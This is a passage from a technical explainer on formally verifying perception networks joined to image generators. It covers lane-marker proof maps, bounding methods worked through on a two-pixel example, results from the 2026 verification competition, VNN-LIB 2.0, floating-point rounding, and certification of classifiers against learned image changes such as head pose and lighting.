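| Proved | 218 (54.5%) | 89 (36.8%) |
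| Counterexample found | 56 (14.0%) | 88 (36.4%) |
| Unknown | 126 (31.5%) | 65 (26.9%) |

The proved share is a lower limit on how much of the space the network handles correctly. If every unknown cell also satisfied the property, the share would rise to 344 of the 400 cells, or 86%. The map gives every cell the same weight, but a car spends more time in some positions than in others, so these shares are not probabilities of success on the road. The remaining 14% of cells are red, but a red cell may fail in only one corner, so 14% is not an error rate either.

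The 218 proofs can be compared with the number possible for a network that ignores the image and always returns the same distance. Such a network is within 0.25 metres of the truth over a band less than half a metre wide, which holds three columns of the grid, or 60 cells. The real network has far more proofs than that, so the map reflects an ability to estimate distance from the image.

It is less clear which positions the map covers. Serrano and colleagues describe the setup as covering distances from 3 down to 0.37 metres on the left of the marker and angles from −0.03 to 0.17 radians, but when presenting the results they give distances from 3 metres to zero and angles from −0.1 to 0.2. The cells would be about 13 centimetres by 0.01 radians in the first case, and 15 centimetres by 0.015 radians in the second. They also report counterexamples close to the marker at negative angles, which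 fits the wider range better because the narrower one contains few negative angles. The discrepancy doesn't affect the counts, but it matters because the method's appeal is that each cell corresponds to definite physical positions.

The whole map took 208.43 hours, with up to five cells running at once on a machine with 24 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. Cells with counterexamples generally finished sooner than cells with proofs, because a search can stop at the first failure, while a proof has to account for every point.

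### Counterexamples as places

The other cluster of failures lay near 3 metres at positive angles. This pattern can be seen without inspecting any images, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that such patterns can reveal gaps in the training data.

After the network is retrained on extra images from the failing positions, a second run over the same grid shows whether any blue cells have turned red. This extends ordinary regression testing from a finite list of cases to everything inside the cells.

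An engineer can also use a counterexample's position to check whether the decoder or the perception network caused the failure. Placing the simulator's camera at 2.9 metres and 0.15 radians produces a new image of the same view. If the network estimates the distance correctly from that image, the failure was an artefact of the decoder drawing the view badly. If the error persists, the network has a real weakness, at least in simulation. It would be sensible to make this check before training on the decoder's pictures, since a network can get better at reading badly drawn images and turn cells blue without improving on the road.

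The car cannot use the map alone to determine when its camera is unreliable. Looking up the right cell requires the car's distance and angle, and the distance is what the perception network is meant to estimate. A second sensor could help, or a designer could keep the car out of the red regions.

### Adding a broken line

Real lane markers wear away, so for the second experiment Serrano and colleagues applied a diagonal mask to training images at random, leaving breaks of varying width in the line. The first perception network did not work on the new images, so they built another. The new network averages the image down to 8 × 8 values, applies one small convolutional filter, and passes the result through a layer of 32 units to the output. It has roughly 1,200 adjustable weights, compared with 138 million in VGGNet-16, a photograph classifier that also appears in the verification competition.

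The decoder now needs the width of the break, which the configuration does not contain. A conditional variational autoencoder supplies this width as the latent variable $z$.

As described earlier, the encoder can also store some of the distance in $z$. The penalty that keeps $z$ near its reference distribution discourages this duplication but evidently did not prevent it. The duplication does no harm in training, because $c$ and $z$ always come from the same image and so agree. During verification, however, the solver chooses $c$ and $z$ independently, so it can combine the configuration for 0.8 metres with a value of $z$ that belongs to 1 metre, a mismatch that never occurred in the decoder's training.

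The small encoder that Serrano and colleagues settled on reduces each image to two numbers before computing $z$. The decoder already receives the distance and angle directly, so the encoder presumably uses its limited capacity to represent the largest remaining difference between images, which is the break.

That remedy depends on one kind of leftover variation being dominant. If the images vary in both broken lines and lighting, a tight encoder might drop one or mix the two. *Stochastic World Models* uses no encoder. Its simulator records the physical quantities behind each latent variable along with the image, so training can supply them as labels. The generator builds the shapes from the position alone, then uses the latents to rescale and shift whole channels of the nearly finished image. This design is meant to let the latents change the scene's appearance but not its geometry. However,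 someone must name and record the variation in advance, which Serrano and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Geng and colleagues go further and leave latents out. They argue that when a latent has no physical meaning, engineers have to choose a generous range for it, so the verifier must cover many images that the camera would never produce. On four control tasks, their latent-free decoder gave bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a conditional GAN with two latents. However, such a decoder generates only one image for each configuration, as in Serrano and colleagues' first experiment, so a proof obtained with it would not cover a worn marker unless wear were one of the configuration variables.

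The grid for the map with breaks had 242 cells, with 11 × 11 in distance and angle and two in $z$, from −0.1 to 0 and from 0 to 0.1. Serrano and colleagues also ran the same grid separately for $z$ between 0.2 and 0.3. If the reference distribution is the usual standard normal, only about 8% of random draws fall between −0.1 and 0.1. The map covers a narrow range of the breaks that the decoder can draw.

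The range of distances is also narrow, from 1 to 0.75 metres left of the marker, while the tolerance rose to half a metre. This makes the specification weak. A network that returned 0.875 metres for every image would be wrong by at most 0.125 metres and would pass all 242 cells. In the first experiment, a network with a constant output would pass 60 of the 400 cells.

The 89 proofs are thus poor evidence that the network can detect a broken marker. The 88 counterexamples are more informative, because each is a generated view, from within a strip of road 25 centimetres wide, for which the estimate is wrong by at least half a metre. The fall in the proved share from 54.5% to 36.8% cannot be attributed to the breaks alone, since the perception network, the tolerance, the shape of the cells and the range of angles (now −0.25 to 0.2 radians) also changed.

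A counterexample from this map is a triple $(d,\theta,z)$. Only $d$ and $\theta$ describe a position, but a program can still feed all three values back to the decoder to produce more images of that kind.

### The price of another variable

With 20 divisions per axis, each new variable multiplies the number of grid cells by 20. A six-variable grid might cover the car's distance and angle, the camera's height and tilt, the strength of the light and the width of a break. The first experiment averaged 31 minutes per cell, and the table assumes the same rate for larger spaces.

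| Variables | Cells | Time at 31 minutes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 208 hours |
| 3 | 8,000 | 174 days |
| 4 | 160,000 | 9.5 years |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 190 years |
| 6 | 64 million | 3,800 years |

The figure in the last row, about 33 million hours, is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that a cell with six variables is as quick to check as a cell with two, which is probably optimistic. It also assumes the solver and hardware of 2020, which is much too pessimistic. Because the cells are independent, a thousand machines would do the work in a thousandth of the time.

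Later verifiers are far faster. Geng and colleagues needed about 0.65 seconds per cell for images of 96 × 96 pixels, and each computation covered 20 steps of a control loop. At that speed, 64 million cells would take around 16 months on one machine. The comparison is rough, because quickly computed bounds leave more cells unknown than a slower solver does. Even if the speed-up really is about 2,900 times, it doesn't offset the addition of three variables, which multiplies the number of cells by 8,000.

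Making the cells larger reduces their number, but the verifier is unlikely to prove much about them. With six variables and a budget of 400 cells, each axis gets fewer than three divisions, so the lane-marker cells would be a metre or more wide. The verifier already returned "unknown" for a third of the 13- or 15-centimetre cells.

A better approach is to vary the cell size, using large cells where the network is comfortably accurate and small ones only near a boundary or where the bounds are loose. Geng and colleagues start with the whole space and split only the cells that stay unknown. They first run 1,000 quick simulations to predict where the property changes from true to false. If an unknown cell straddles the predicted boundary, they split it there. Otherwise, they estimate which variable most influences the controller's actions and halve the cell along that variable. They use the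 predictions only to choose where to split and what to try first. Every verdict comes from the verifier, so a bad prediction can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

They tested this on CartPole, a standard exercise with four variables in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Halving a cell along all four variables at once creates 16 new cells, while halving it along one creates two. After 800 seconds, splitting along all four had left 21.88% of the starting states unknown, and splitting along one had left 8.18%. The smallest permitted cell was 1/64 of the range along each variable. A uniform grid of such cells would have had almost 17 million of them, and 800 seconds allows little more than a thousand calls to the verifier.

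An average time per cell can also hide large differences between cells. *Stochastic World Models* reports a map of 10,000 cells for an emergency-braking system. The procedure settled every cell in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, but the first 80% of the cells took only about 160 of those hours. The procedure tries random states and latent values in each cell before it attempts a proof, and this sampling found most of the failures. One confirmed failure is enough to mark a cell, so the procedure can reserve its heavy computation for cells that might be safe.

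Each cell also becomes harder to verify as the two networks grow. Serrano and colleagues regard the limits of verification tools as the main drawback of their approach. The tools scaled badly to large networks or accepted only certain kinds of layer, which restricted the choice of both perception network and generator. A more faithful decoder usually has more units, and the verifier has to reason about those as well as the units of the network under test.

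## How verifiers handle a generator joined to a perception network

A cell in a proof map can stay purple even though the perception network is correct everywhere in it, depending on how the verifier bounds the joined network. A two-pixel example is small enough to compare the main methods by hand.

The generator takes a distance $d$ between 1 and 3 metres and produces one pixel that brightens with distance and one that darkens. The perception network estimates the distance from the difference between the two:

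$$x_1=\frac d4,\qquad x_2=1-\frac d4,\qquad P=2.4(x_1-x_2)+2.2.$$

The estimate must be less than 0.25 metres from the true value. Substituting the pixels into the last formula gives $P=1.2d-0.2$, so the error is $P-d=0.2(d-1)$. The error is zero at one metre and reaches 0.25 metres at $d=2.25$, so the property holds below 2.25 metres and fails at and beyond it. A verifier starts from the weights of the separate layers, and the methods differ in how much of this formula they recover.

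### Intervals and lines

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range. For $d$ in $[1,2]$, the first pixel lies in $[0.25,0.5]$ and the second in $[0.5,0.75]$. Their difference lies in $[-0.5,0]$ and the estimate in $[1,2.2]$, which is the estimate's exact range. As in the one-pixel system, the bounds become loose when the verifier subtracts the true distance. The computed error ranges from $1-2=-1$ to $2.2-1=1.2$, which is too wide to show whether the property holds.

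Smaller cells help here too. On $[1,1.1]$ the estimate lies in $[1,1.12]$ and the error in $[-0.1,0.12]$, which proves the property there. If the verifier keeps halving undecided cells, it proves all of $[1,2]$ with 14 cells, the widest 1/8 of a metre and the narrowest 1/32. The cells have to shrink as the true error grows, because a larger error leaves less room for looseness in the bounds. A cell that starts at 2.2 metres must be narrower than about eight millimetres.

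Linear bounds keep $d$ in the calculation. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes backwards through the layers until it has a formula in the input alone, here $P-d=0.2d-0.2$. On $[1,2]$ the error lies between 0 and 0.2, which proves the property for the whole interval at once. On $[1,3]$ the error reaches 0.4 at $d=3$, where the network's estimate is 3.4 metres, so the verifier also finds a counterexample.

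### Relaxing a ReLU

The lines are exact here because the network has no nonlinear step. We can give it two without changing any estimate. Let $z=x_1-x_2$, which equals $d/2-1$, and set

$$h_+=\mathrm{ReLU}(z),\qquad h_-=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z),\qquad P=2.4h_+-2.4h_-+2.2.$$

Below two metres $h_+$ is off and $h_-$ is on, and above two metres it is the other way round. On $[1,2]$ neither unit changes state inside the cell, so the linear proof works as before. On a cell that straddles two metres, the verifier has to enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

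$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier may choose its slope.

The cell $[1.8,2.2]$ shows what this costs. The true error there is between 0.16 and 0.24, so the property holds. With $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1, the upper line for $h_+$ is $0.5z+0.05$. Combining it with the lower line for $h_-$ gives

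$$P-d\;\le\;(1.2\alpha-0.4)\,d+1.12-2.4\alpha.$$

This bound reaches 0.40 if $\alpha=0$ and 0.48 if $\alpha=1$. The best choice, $\alpha=1/3$, gives 0.32. The α in α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, refers to such slopes, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent for each property. No slope is enough to prove the property here, because at $d=2$ the upper line allows $h_+$ to be 0.05 when the real unit outputs 0. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown" or divide the problem.

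### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into parts and bounds each part separately. A verifier can split the cell by the state of a ReLU. If $z\ge0$, then $h_+$ is exactly $z$, and choosing $\alpha=0$ for $h_-$ gives $P\le2.4z+2.2$. If $z\le0$, then $h_+$ is zero, and choosing $\alpha=1$ gives the same line. The error is at most 0.24 in both cases, so one split is enough to prove the property on this cell.

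In larger networks, a condition such as $z\ge0$ involves many inputs and cuts the cell at an angle. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that let the quick linear bounds include these conditions without solving a separate optimisation problem for each case. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, as in the previous year, the best-performing tools all combined linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

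A verifier can also divide the input range. Halving $[1.8,2.2]$ at two metres has the same effect as splitting on the ReLU, because both units switch there. In general, however, splitting on $n$ undecided ReLUs can create $2^n$ cases, while halving each of $k$ inputs once creates $2^k$. A photograph has too many inputs to split this way, but a generator may have only two or five. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks, and CORA splits both at the same time.

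### Exact encodings

A mixed-integer encoding describes each undecided ReLU exactly, with a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a).$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $h=z$, and setting $a=0$ forces $h=0$. An optimisation program can then search for the largest error. It finds exact maximum errors of 0.24 on $[1.8,2.2]$ and 0.4 on $[1,3]$.

If we let $a$ take fractional values, the four inequalities reduce to the relaxation above, with the same upper line. Mixed-integer solvers usually start with this easier problem and then branch on the values of $a$. This is also a form of branch and bound, but each step is slower and more precise. Tight values of $l$ and $u$ help greatly because a unit whose range excludes zero needs no $a$. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks and takes $l$ and $u$ from its linear bounds.

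Star sets keep track of the whole set of values that a layer can produce. A star consists of a centre, some direction vectors and linear constraints on how far one may move along each direction. For $d$ in $[1,3]$, we can write $d=2+s$ with $s$ between −1 and 1, so the images form the star

$$(x_1,x_2)=(0.5,\,0.5)+s\,(0.25,\,-0.25).$$

A linear layer changes the centre and the directions without loss of precision. The star splits into two at the ReLUs, one for negative $s$ and one for positive $s$, and the error is $0.2+0.2s$ in both. The error reaches the tolerance at $s=0.25$, so the method returns every failing distance, from 2.25 to 3 metres, rather than a single counterexample. This would locate the border inside a mixed cell of a proof map, which other methods can only approach by repeated halving. NNV and nnenum, two tools built on star sets, can perform this exact analysis. The number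 of stars may double at each undecided unit, so both tools can also relax a ReLU and keep a single, larger star. Zonotopes, which CORA and PyRAT use, are a variant that needs less computation, in which each direction has its own fixed range and no constraint links the directions.

### What dReal means by "satisfiable"

dReal, the solver behind the lane-marker maps, searches boxes of input values with interval arithmetic. For the two-pixel network, its query would ask whether some $d$ in a given range makes $|P-d|$ at least 0.25. dReal discards any box where its intervals rule this out and splits the others. If no box survives, the query has no solution and the property holds.

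dReal might never rule out a box that lies on the boundary, no matter how small the box becomes, so it stops splitting at a chosen precision $\delta$. A "satisfiable" answer therefore means only that a relaxed formula has a solution, where each inequality may fail by up to $\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $d$ between 1 and 2.24, dReal may return $d=2.24$. The error there is 0.248, which meets the relaxed threshold of 0.24 but does not violate the property. Running the network at the returned value shows whether the violation is real. If it is not, the cell is unknown. An "unsatisfiable" answer needs no such check, because if the relaxed formula has no solution, neither does the original.

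Serrano and colleagues treat the solver's values as satisfying the original formula, and they do not report running the networks on them again. They did evaluate the centre of every cell before calling dReal. A cell whose centre failed this test certainly contains a counterexample, but they do not say how many red cells they found this way. With a small $\delta$, only cells whose worst error is just under the tolerance risk being wrongly marked red. Serrano and colleagues also point out that re-running an "unknown" cell with a smaller $\delta$ may not settle it, however small $\delta$ is.

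### Few inputs, many layers

Serrano and colleagues chose dReal because it supports all common layer types. Their first decoder has two layers of 64 ReLUs followed by 256 sigmoid units, one per pixel, and the perception network has a layer of 64 tanh units. Joining this generator to the perception network leaves only two inputs but raises the number of nonlinear units from 64 to 448.

This exchange often helps, because a verifier can split two inputs many times, but the joined network can still be hard to verify. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance described earlier have five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems about them, within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The joined networks that recover the distance to a vehicle also have five inputs, but they have between 500,000 and 68 million weights, and no tool settled all 21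 problems about them. Agate, an early and still faulty tool that relies on interval arithmetic and input splitting, proved 85 of the collision-avoidance properties and none of the vehicle-distance properties.

The type of unit also matters. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped functions that keep pixel values within a fixed range. Splitting a ReLU once leaves a straight line on each side, but splitting a sigmoid or tanh leaves curves, so some slack always remains.

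Normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing through a network. Batch normalisation uses fixed values after training, which makes it linear and easy to verify. Layer normalisation divides by a spread calculated from the current input, so the verifier has to bound a quotient whose numerator and denominator both vary.

Attention layers multiply computed values together, and interval arithmetic can bound such products loosely. In the two-pixel example, when $d$ ranges from 1 to 3, each pixel lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so interval arithmetic puts their product between 0.0625 and 0.5625. The true range is 0.1875 to 0.25, an eighth as wide. The weights in an attention layer also usually come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so a change in one score affects all the weights.

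The α,β-CROWN team had to simplify the image classifiers in its own attention-based benchmark. It limited them to two or three layers with few attention heads, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation.

### Refining a sigmoid where it matters

One way to reduce the slack of a sigmoid is to bound it with many short line segments from the start. The last layer of an image generator has one sigmoid for every pixel value, however, so the number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable. Wu and colleagues start with a coarse enclosure and improve it only where it has produced a false alarm. This approach, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is common in software verification. Writing the sigmoid as $\rho(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$, their procedure runs as follows:

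1. Compute a range for the input of every sigmoid, and enclose the curve over that range between two straight lines.
2. Pass the result to a verifier for piecewise linear networks, in their case Marabou. If Marabou proves the property, it holds for the original network too, because the enclosure contains everything the real network can do.
3. Otherwise Marabou returns a candidate counterexample, which assigns a value to every unit. For each sigmoid, this gives an input $p$ and a supposed output $q$. Check whether $q=\rho(p)$.
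4. If this is true of every sigmoid, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
5. If not, take sigmoids for which it is false and give each one a new bound made of two line segments that meet at the true point $(p,\rho(p))$. The bound is

$$b(v)=\rho(p)+\begin{cases}\beta(v-p)&\text{if }v\le p,\\ \gamma(v-p)&\text{if }v>p.\end{cases}$$

6. If $q$ was too high, require the sigmoid's output to be at most $b(v)$. If $q$ was too low, require it to be at least $b(v)$. Then return to step 2.

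Wu and colleagues prove that there are always slopes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for which the bound excludes the false point without cutting off any of the real curve.

Suppose a sigmoid's input ranges from 0 to 2. Its output rises from 0.5 to 0.881 along a curve that bends downwards, so the straight line between the ends is a valid lower bound. At $v=1$ this line is at 0.690, while the true output is 0.731. The enclosure therefore includes a candidate with $p=1$ and $q=0.70$, which the network cannot produce. The new lower bound runs from the left end of the curve to the point $(1, 0.731)$ with slope 0.231, then to the right end with slope 0.150. It excludes the candidate and tightens the enclosure nearby, for example shrinking the gap below the curve at $v=0.5$ from 0.027 to 0.007.

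Each new bound has a corner, so Marabou must handle another case distinction. Wu and colleagues therefore add at most 30 bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round. In a trial on ten problems with handwritten digits, this setting solved all of them. Starting with 50 and increasing the limit by half each round solved only seven within the time allowed.

The refinement is sound but not guaranteed to finish quickly, because each round excludes the latest false counterexample and infinitely many similar ones may remain. On ordinary local robustness, an existing method that bounds groups of units together proved 230 properties across four networks with sigmoid units, and adding the refinement raised this to 299. The average time per proof also rose, from 136 to 324 seconds for the network that gained most. The refinement also enlarged the range of learned image changes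 that the verifier could certify, as the next section describes.

### Results from the competitions

The verification competition has grown recently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets. Three of the 24 join a generator to another network:

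- 21 problems on recovering the distance to a vehicle from a conditional GAN's images
- 60 on an aircraft taxiing controller that receives generated views of the runway
- 72 on a digit classifier that receives images sheared by a learned generator

The table shows eight tools' results on the first set. The organisers allowed six hours for all 21 problems, an average of about 17 minutes each.

| Tool | Main way of computing bounds | Proved | Counterexample found |
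|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds | 8 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets | 8 | 12 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 8 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | Relaxation with a logic-based search | 4 | 12 |
| NNV | Star sets | 0 | 11 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 0 | 7 |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | 0 | 6 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 0 | 1 |

The tools differ much more in how many properties they proved than in how many counterexamples they found. NNV found almost as many counterexamples as the winner but proved nothing, probably because it searches for them by running the network on sample inputs, which takes little compute even when the network has many layers. PyRAT and CORA both represent sets as zonotopes, but PyRAT proved eight properties and CORA proved none, so the set representation doesn't determine the outcome. Differences in branching, supported layers and GPU use presumably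 matter at least as much.

These results are encouraging for generate-and-verify methods because today's best tools can handle generators far larger than the 2020 decoder, including some with attention layers. But each problem restricts the distance and the four latent variables to small ranges, so one proof covers one cell of a map. The competition results do not show how long a complete map over all five variables would take.

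The specification is also weaker than the accuracy property. It confines the true distance to a small interval and requires every estimate to lie in a slightly wider interval with the same centre. For example, the true distance might be between 1.9 and 2.1 metres and the permitted estimates between 1.8 and 2.2. A network that estimates 2.2 metres when the true distance is 1.9 would then pass, although its error is 0.3 metres.

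### Writing the query in VNN-LIB 2.0

The competition states its specifications in a language called VNN-LIB, and the networks come in separate ONNX files. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input and one output, and it left many details undefined. The designers of the taxiing problems needed a condition that linked the output to the input, so they worked around the language's limits by adding a connection that copies the input values to the output.

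Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language a precise grammar and meaning, which they also formalised in the proof assistant Agda. The main part of a query for the two-pixel system on $[1,2]$ could look like this:

```
(declare-network joined
  (declare-input d float64 [1])
  (declare-output P float64 [1]))
(assert (and (>= d[0] 1.0) (<= d[0] 2.0)))
(assert (or (>= (- P[0] d[0]) 0.25)
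            (>= (- d[0] P[0]) 0.25)))
```

The last assertion describes a failure of accuracy, in line with the reversed convention mentioned earlier.

Version 2.0 also allows a query to refer to several networks and their hidden layers. An engineer could declare the generator and the perception network separately and state that the generator's output is the perception network's input. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks before verification because nobody deploys the merged file. With separate files, the verifier can analyse the same perception network that will run in the car.

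All 24 sets in the 2026 main track came with specifications in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of the version 2.0 specifications and fell back on version 1.0 when a specification used a construct they did not support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Rounding can change a verdict at the boundary of a property, as it does for the two-pixel network. At $d=2.25$, the exact error is 0.25, so the property fails. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic gives the same result if we compute the pixels first and then the estimate. But if we use the mathematically equivalent formula $P=1.2d-0.2$, rounding makes the computed error about 0.2499999999999996, and the property appears to hold. Compilers and graphics processors regularly reorder calculations in this way to save time.

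The discrepancy is tiny here, but a large network performs millions of operations, and their accumulated rounding errors could invalidate a proof that succeeds by a narrow margin. The verifier also introduces rounding errors when it computes its bounds. A tool can guard against this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. α,β-CROWN uses standard 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. For a perception network, a simple precaution is to prove a slightly stricter tolerance, such as 0.249 metres, and show separately that rounding error cannot exceed the difference from the required tolerance.

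VNN-LIB 2.0 requires a query to state the number type of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point. Roy and colleagues also define a version of the language in which all values are real numbers. These features make a mismatch between a real-valued solver and floating-point execution visible, but they don't make the solver correct for that execution. ONNX still has no formal definition of what each of its operations computes.

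In 2026 the competition added a separate category for counterexamples that succeed only within a tolerance. Before that, one tool could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to a loosened version of it. A tool still gets its points for such a counterexample, but it no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

Software bugs are harder to guard against than rounding. The organisers usually learn that a claimed proof is wrong only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so an error that no tool exposes goes unpenalised. One set of problems addresses this by hiding counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. Vibecheck, which an AI coding assistant wrote for its developers over two months, finished second overall with no wrong answers on the organisers' list. This good record does not prove that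 the program is correct.

As a stronger safeguard, the verifier can output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Marabou can already do this, but the proof grows with the number of case splits, which may be exponential in the number of neurons. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose proving the property for a smaller network and separately proving that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original. They obtain the smaller network by merging neurons with similar ranges and adding the resulting uncertainty to the next layer as an interval.

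In the two-pixel system on $[1.8,2.2]$, both pixels lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so they are natural candidates for merging. Removing both makes the estimate uncertain by ±0.24 and gives an error range of $[-0.24,0.64]$. This range is too wide to prove anything, so the method would have to restore the pixels and try again. Elboher and colleagues have worked out the theory but have not yet tested how much it shortens the proofs. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require checkable proofs from every tool.

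## Verifying classifiers against learned changes in an image

A lane-marker proof starts from a position and checks an estimate. For a classifier, people usually start from a labelled photograph and ask whether the label survives a change such as a turn of the head, a new moustache, fog or different lighting. Nobody has a usable formula for these changes, so a generator $G$ has to supply the altered pictures. Given a photograph $x$ with label $y$ and a set $Z$ of latent values, the property is

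$$\forall z\in Z:\quad f(G(x,z))=y.$$

Researchers have used either a line segment or a small region for $Z$. The choice affects which verifiers work and how many images a proof covers.

### A line from one head pose to another

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face as a point $e_1$ in latent space and its mirror image as $e_2$. The decoder generates images of the head at intermediate angles from the points on the line between them, although nobody has described mathematically how a face turns. Their verifier, ApproxLine, checks whether a second network, which detects attributes such as "bald", gives the same answer for every image decoded from that line.

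The latent segment is straight, but the decoder maps it to a curved path through image space. Halfway between a face looking left and a face looking right, the decoder produces a face looking at the camera, whereas the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images shows both faces overlaid. Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds are all convex, so any that contain both end images also contain this average. As with the bars and crosses in the rotation example, a verifier that encloses the whole path in one convex shape succeeds only if the detector also gives the right answer on such meaningless images.

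Sotoudeh and Thakur's exact method, published in 2019, avoids this by splitting the segment wherever a ReLU switches on or off, as the exact star sets described earlier do. The resulting chain of shorter segments contains exactly the images on the path, but image generators can produce too many segments to track. ApproxLine keeps the long segments and replaces runs of short neighbouring ones with boxes, which it tracks by interval arithmetic.

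In a simplified version of Mirman and colleagues' example, a layer has two values and the path runs through $(1,2)$, $(-1,3)$, $(-1,3.5)$, $(1,4.5)$ and $(3.5,2)$. A random point on the latent segment maps to the four pieces between these points with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

1. The ReLUs set negative values to zero. The first and third pieces cross zero at their midpoints, so each splits in two. The six resulting pieces have probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.
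2. The first five pieces are short and close together. ApproxLine replaces them with the box from $(0,2)$ to $(1,4.5)$, which receives their total probability of 0.6.
3. Suppose the detector answers "bald" when the first value is below 2. The whole box qualifies. On the remaining segment the first value rises from 1 to 3.5 and passes 2 after 40% of the length, which contributes $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. The detector therefore answers "bald" on exactly 76% of the path.

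If the threshold were 0.5 instead of 2, it would cut through the box. ApproxLine records that the box holds 60% of the path but not where in the box that part lies, so it could only report a share between 0% and 60%. The exact method would find the true share, 50%.

A deterministic certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer at every point of the segment. ApproxLine's probabilistic certificate gives lower and upper bounds on the share of the segment where the answer stays the same. These bounds are as certain as the deterministic result, because "probability" refers only to picking a point on the segment at random.

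### What ApproxLine proved about faces

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64 × 64 pixel portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 units and the detector 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs, with each pair showing the same person with the same attributes, the two bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and the computation took under 30 seconds. A fast zonotope method proved nothing, and the exact method often ran out of GPU memory.

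Random sampling often exceeded its 60-second limit, but the required precision was high. Estimating a proportion near one half with a 99.99% confidence interval 0.002 wide takes nearly four million samples. An interval ten times as wide takes a hundredth as many and might be precise enough for many purposes.

Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay constant as one portrait turns into its mirror image. They also computed a "moustache" direction from 80,000 training images and moved another portrait along it. Thirty attributes, including "bald" and "young", provably stayed constant, but "no beard" did not. The detector's answer matched the expected one on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

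The narrow bounds do not explain the failure on the remaining 16.5%. The detector may mistake a moustache for a beard. But many men with moustaches also have beards, so the direction may encode both. The decoder would then add a beard, and the detector's changed output would be correct. Mirman and colleagues allow for this ambiguity. One can use a trusted generator to test a detector, or the reverse, and someone who trusts neither can still check whether they are consistent. Without a separate reason to trust the decoder, the "no beard" result is evidence only about whether the decoder and detector are consistent.

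The 2021 version of this work is known as GenProve.

### Learning a region from pairs of photographs

A line between two encodings requires a picture at each end, or at least a known direction. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead learn from many pairs how photographs tend to change. Each pair consists of a photograph $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$, such as the same scene under another lamp. They train a conditional variational autoencoder whose condition is the photograph itself. For each photograph, one part of the network gives a centre $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$ in latent space, and the learned perturbation set is

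$$S(x)=\{G(x,\,\mu(x)+u\,\sigma(x)) : \|u\|_2\le\epsilon\}.$$

Such a set is useful only if it includes the changes that really happen. Wong and Kolter therefore ask whether $S(x)$ contains an image within some distance $\delta$ of the real $\tilde x$, and prove that good training ensures this. The argument has three steps:

1. Training keeps the average squared reconstruction error small. Call this average $s$, taken over the encoder's random latent draws for the pair.
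2. Take a ball that holds a share $1-\alpha$ of those draws. At least one point in it has an error of at most $s/(1-\alpha)$, since otherwise the average would exceed $s$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the error there is at most 1.11 times the average.
3. This ball is centred on an encoding that the encoder computed with knowledge of $\tilde x$, whereas $S(x)$ may use only $x$. Training also keeps the two distributions close, so a somewhat larger ball around $\mu(x)$ contains the same point.

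The radius of the larger ball is $\epsilon=Br+\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$, where $r$ is the radius that contains a fraction $1-\alpha$ of a standard normal distribution, $K_i$ bounds the mismatch between the two distributions in dimension $i$, and $B$ is a constant that depends on the $K_i$. With perfect training, $\epsilon$ shrinks to $r$ and the error falls to zero, though Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may never reach this limit.

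The theorem guarantees that the set contains an approximation of the real change. However, the set may also contain pictures with a different label, and the approximation can be rough compared with the perturbations that verifiers certify. On CIFAR-10, with 12 artificial corruptions such as blur, snow and fog, the mean squared error per pixel was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of 0.07, or 18 brightness steps, whereas the norm balls that verifiers certify on the same dataset allow two or eight steps. So even a perfect proof over $S(x)$, combined with a proof of local robustness, would not normally cover the real corrupted photograph.

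The radius does have some meaning for this generator, even though nobody designed its latent space. Wong and Kolter found that at a radius of 5, the set contained all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but left out frost, fog and snow.

### Certificates by majority vote

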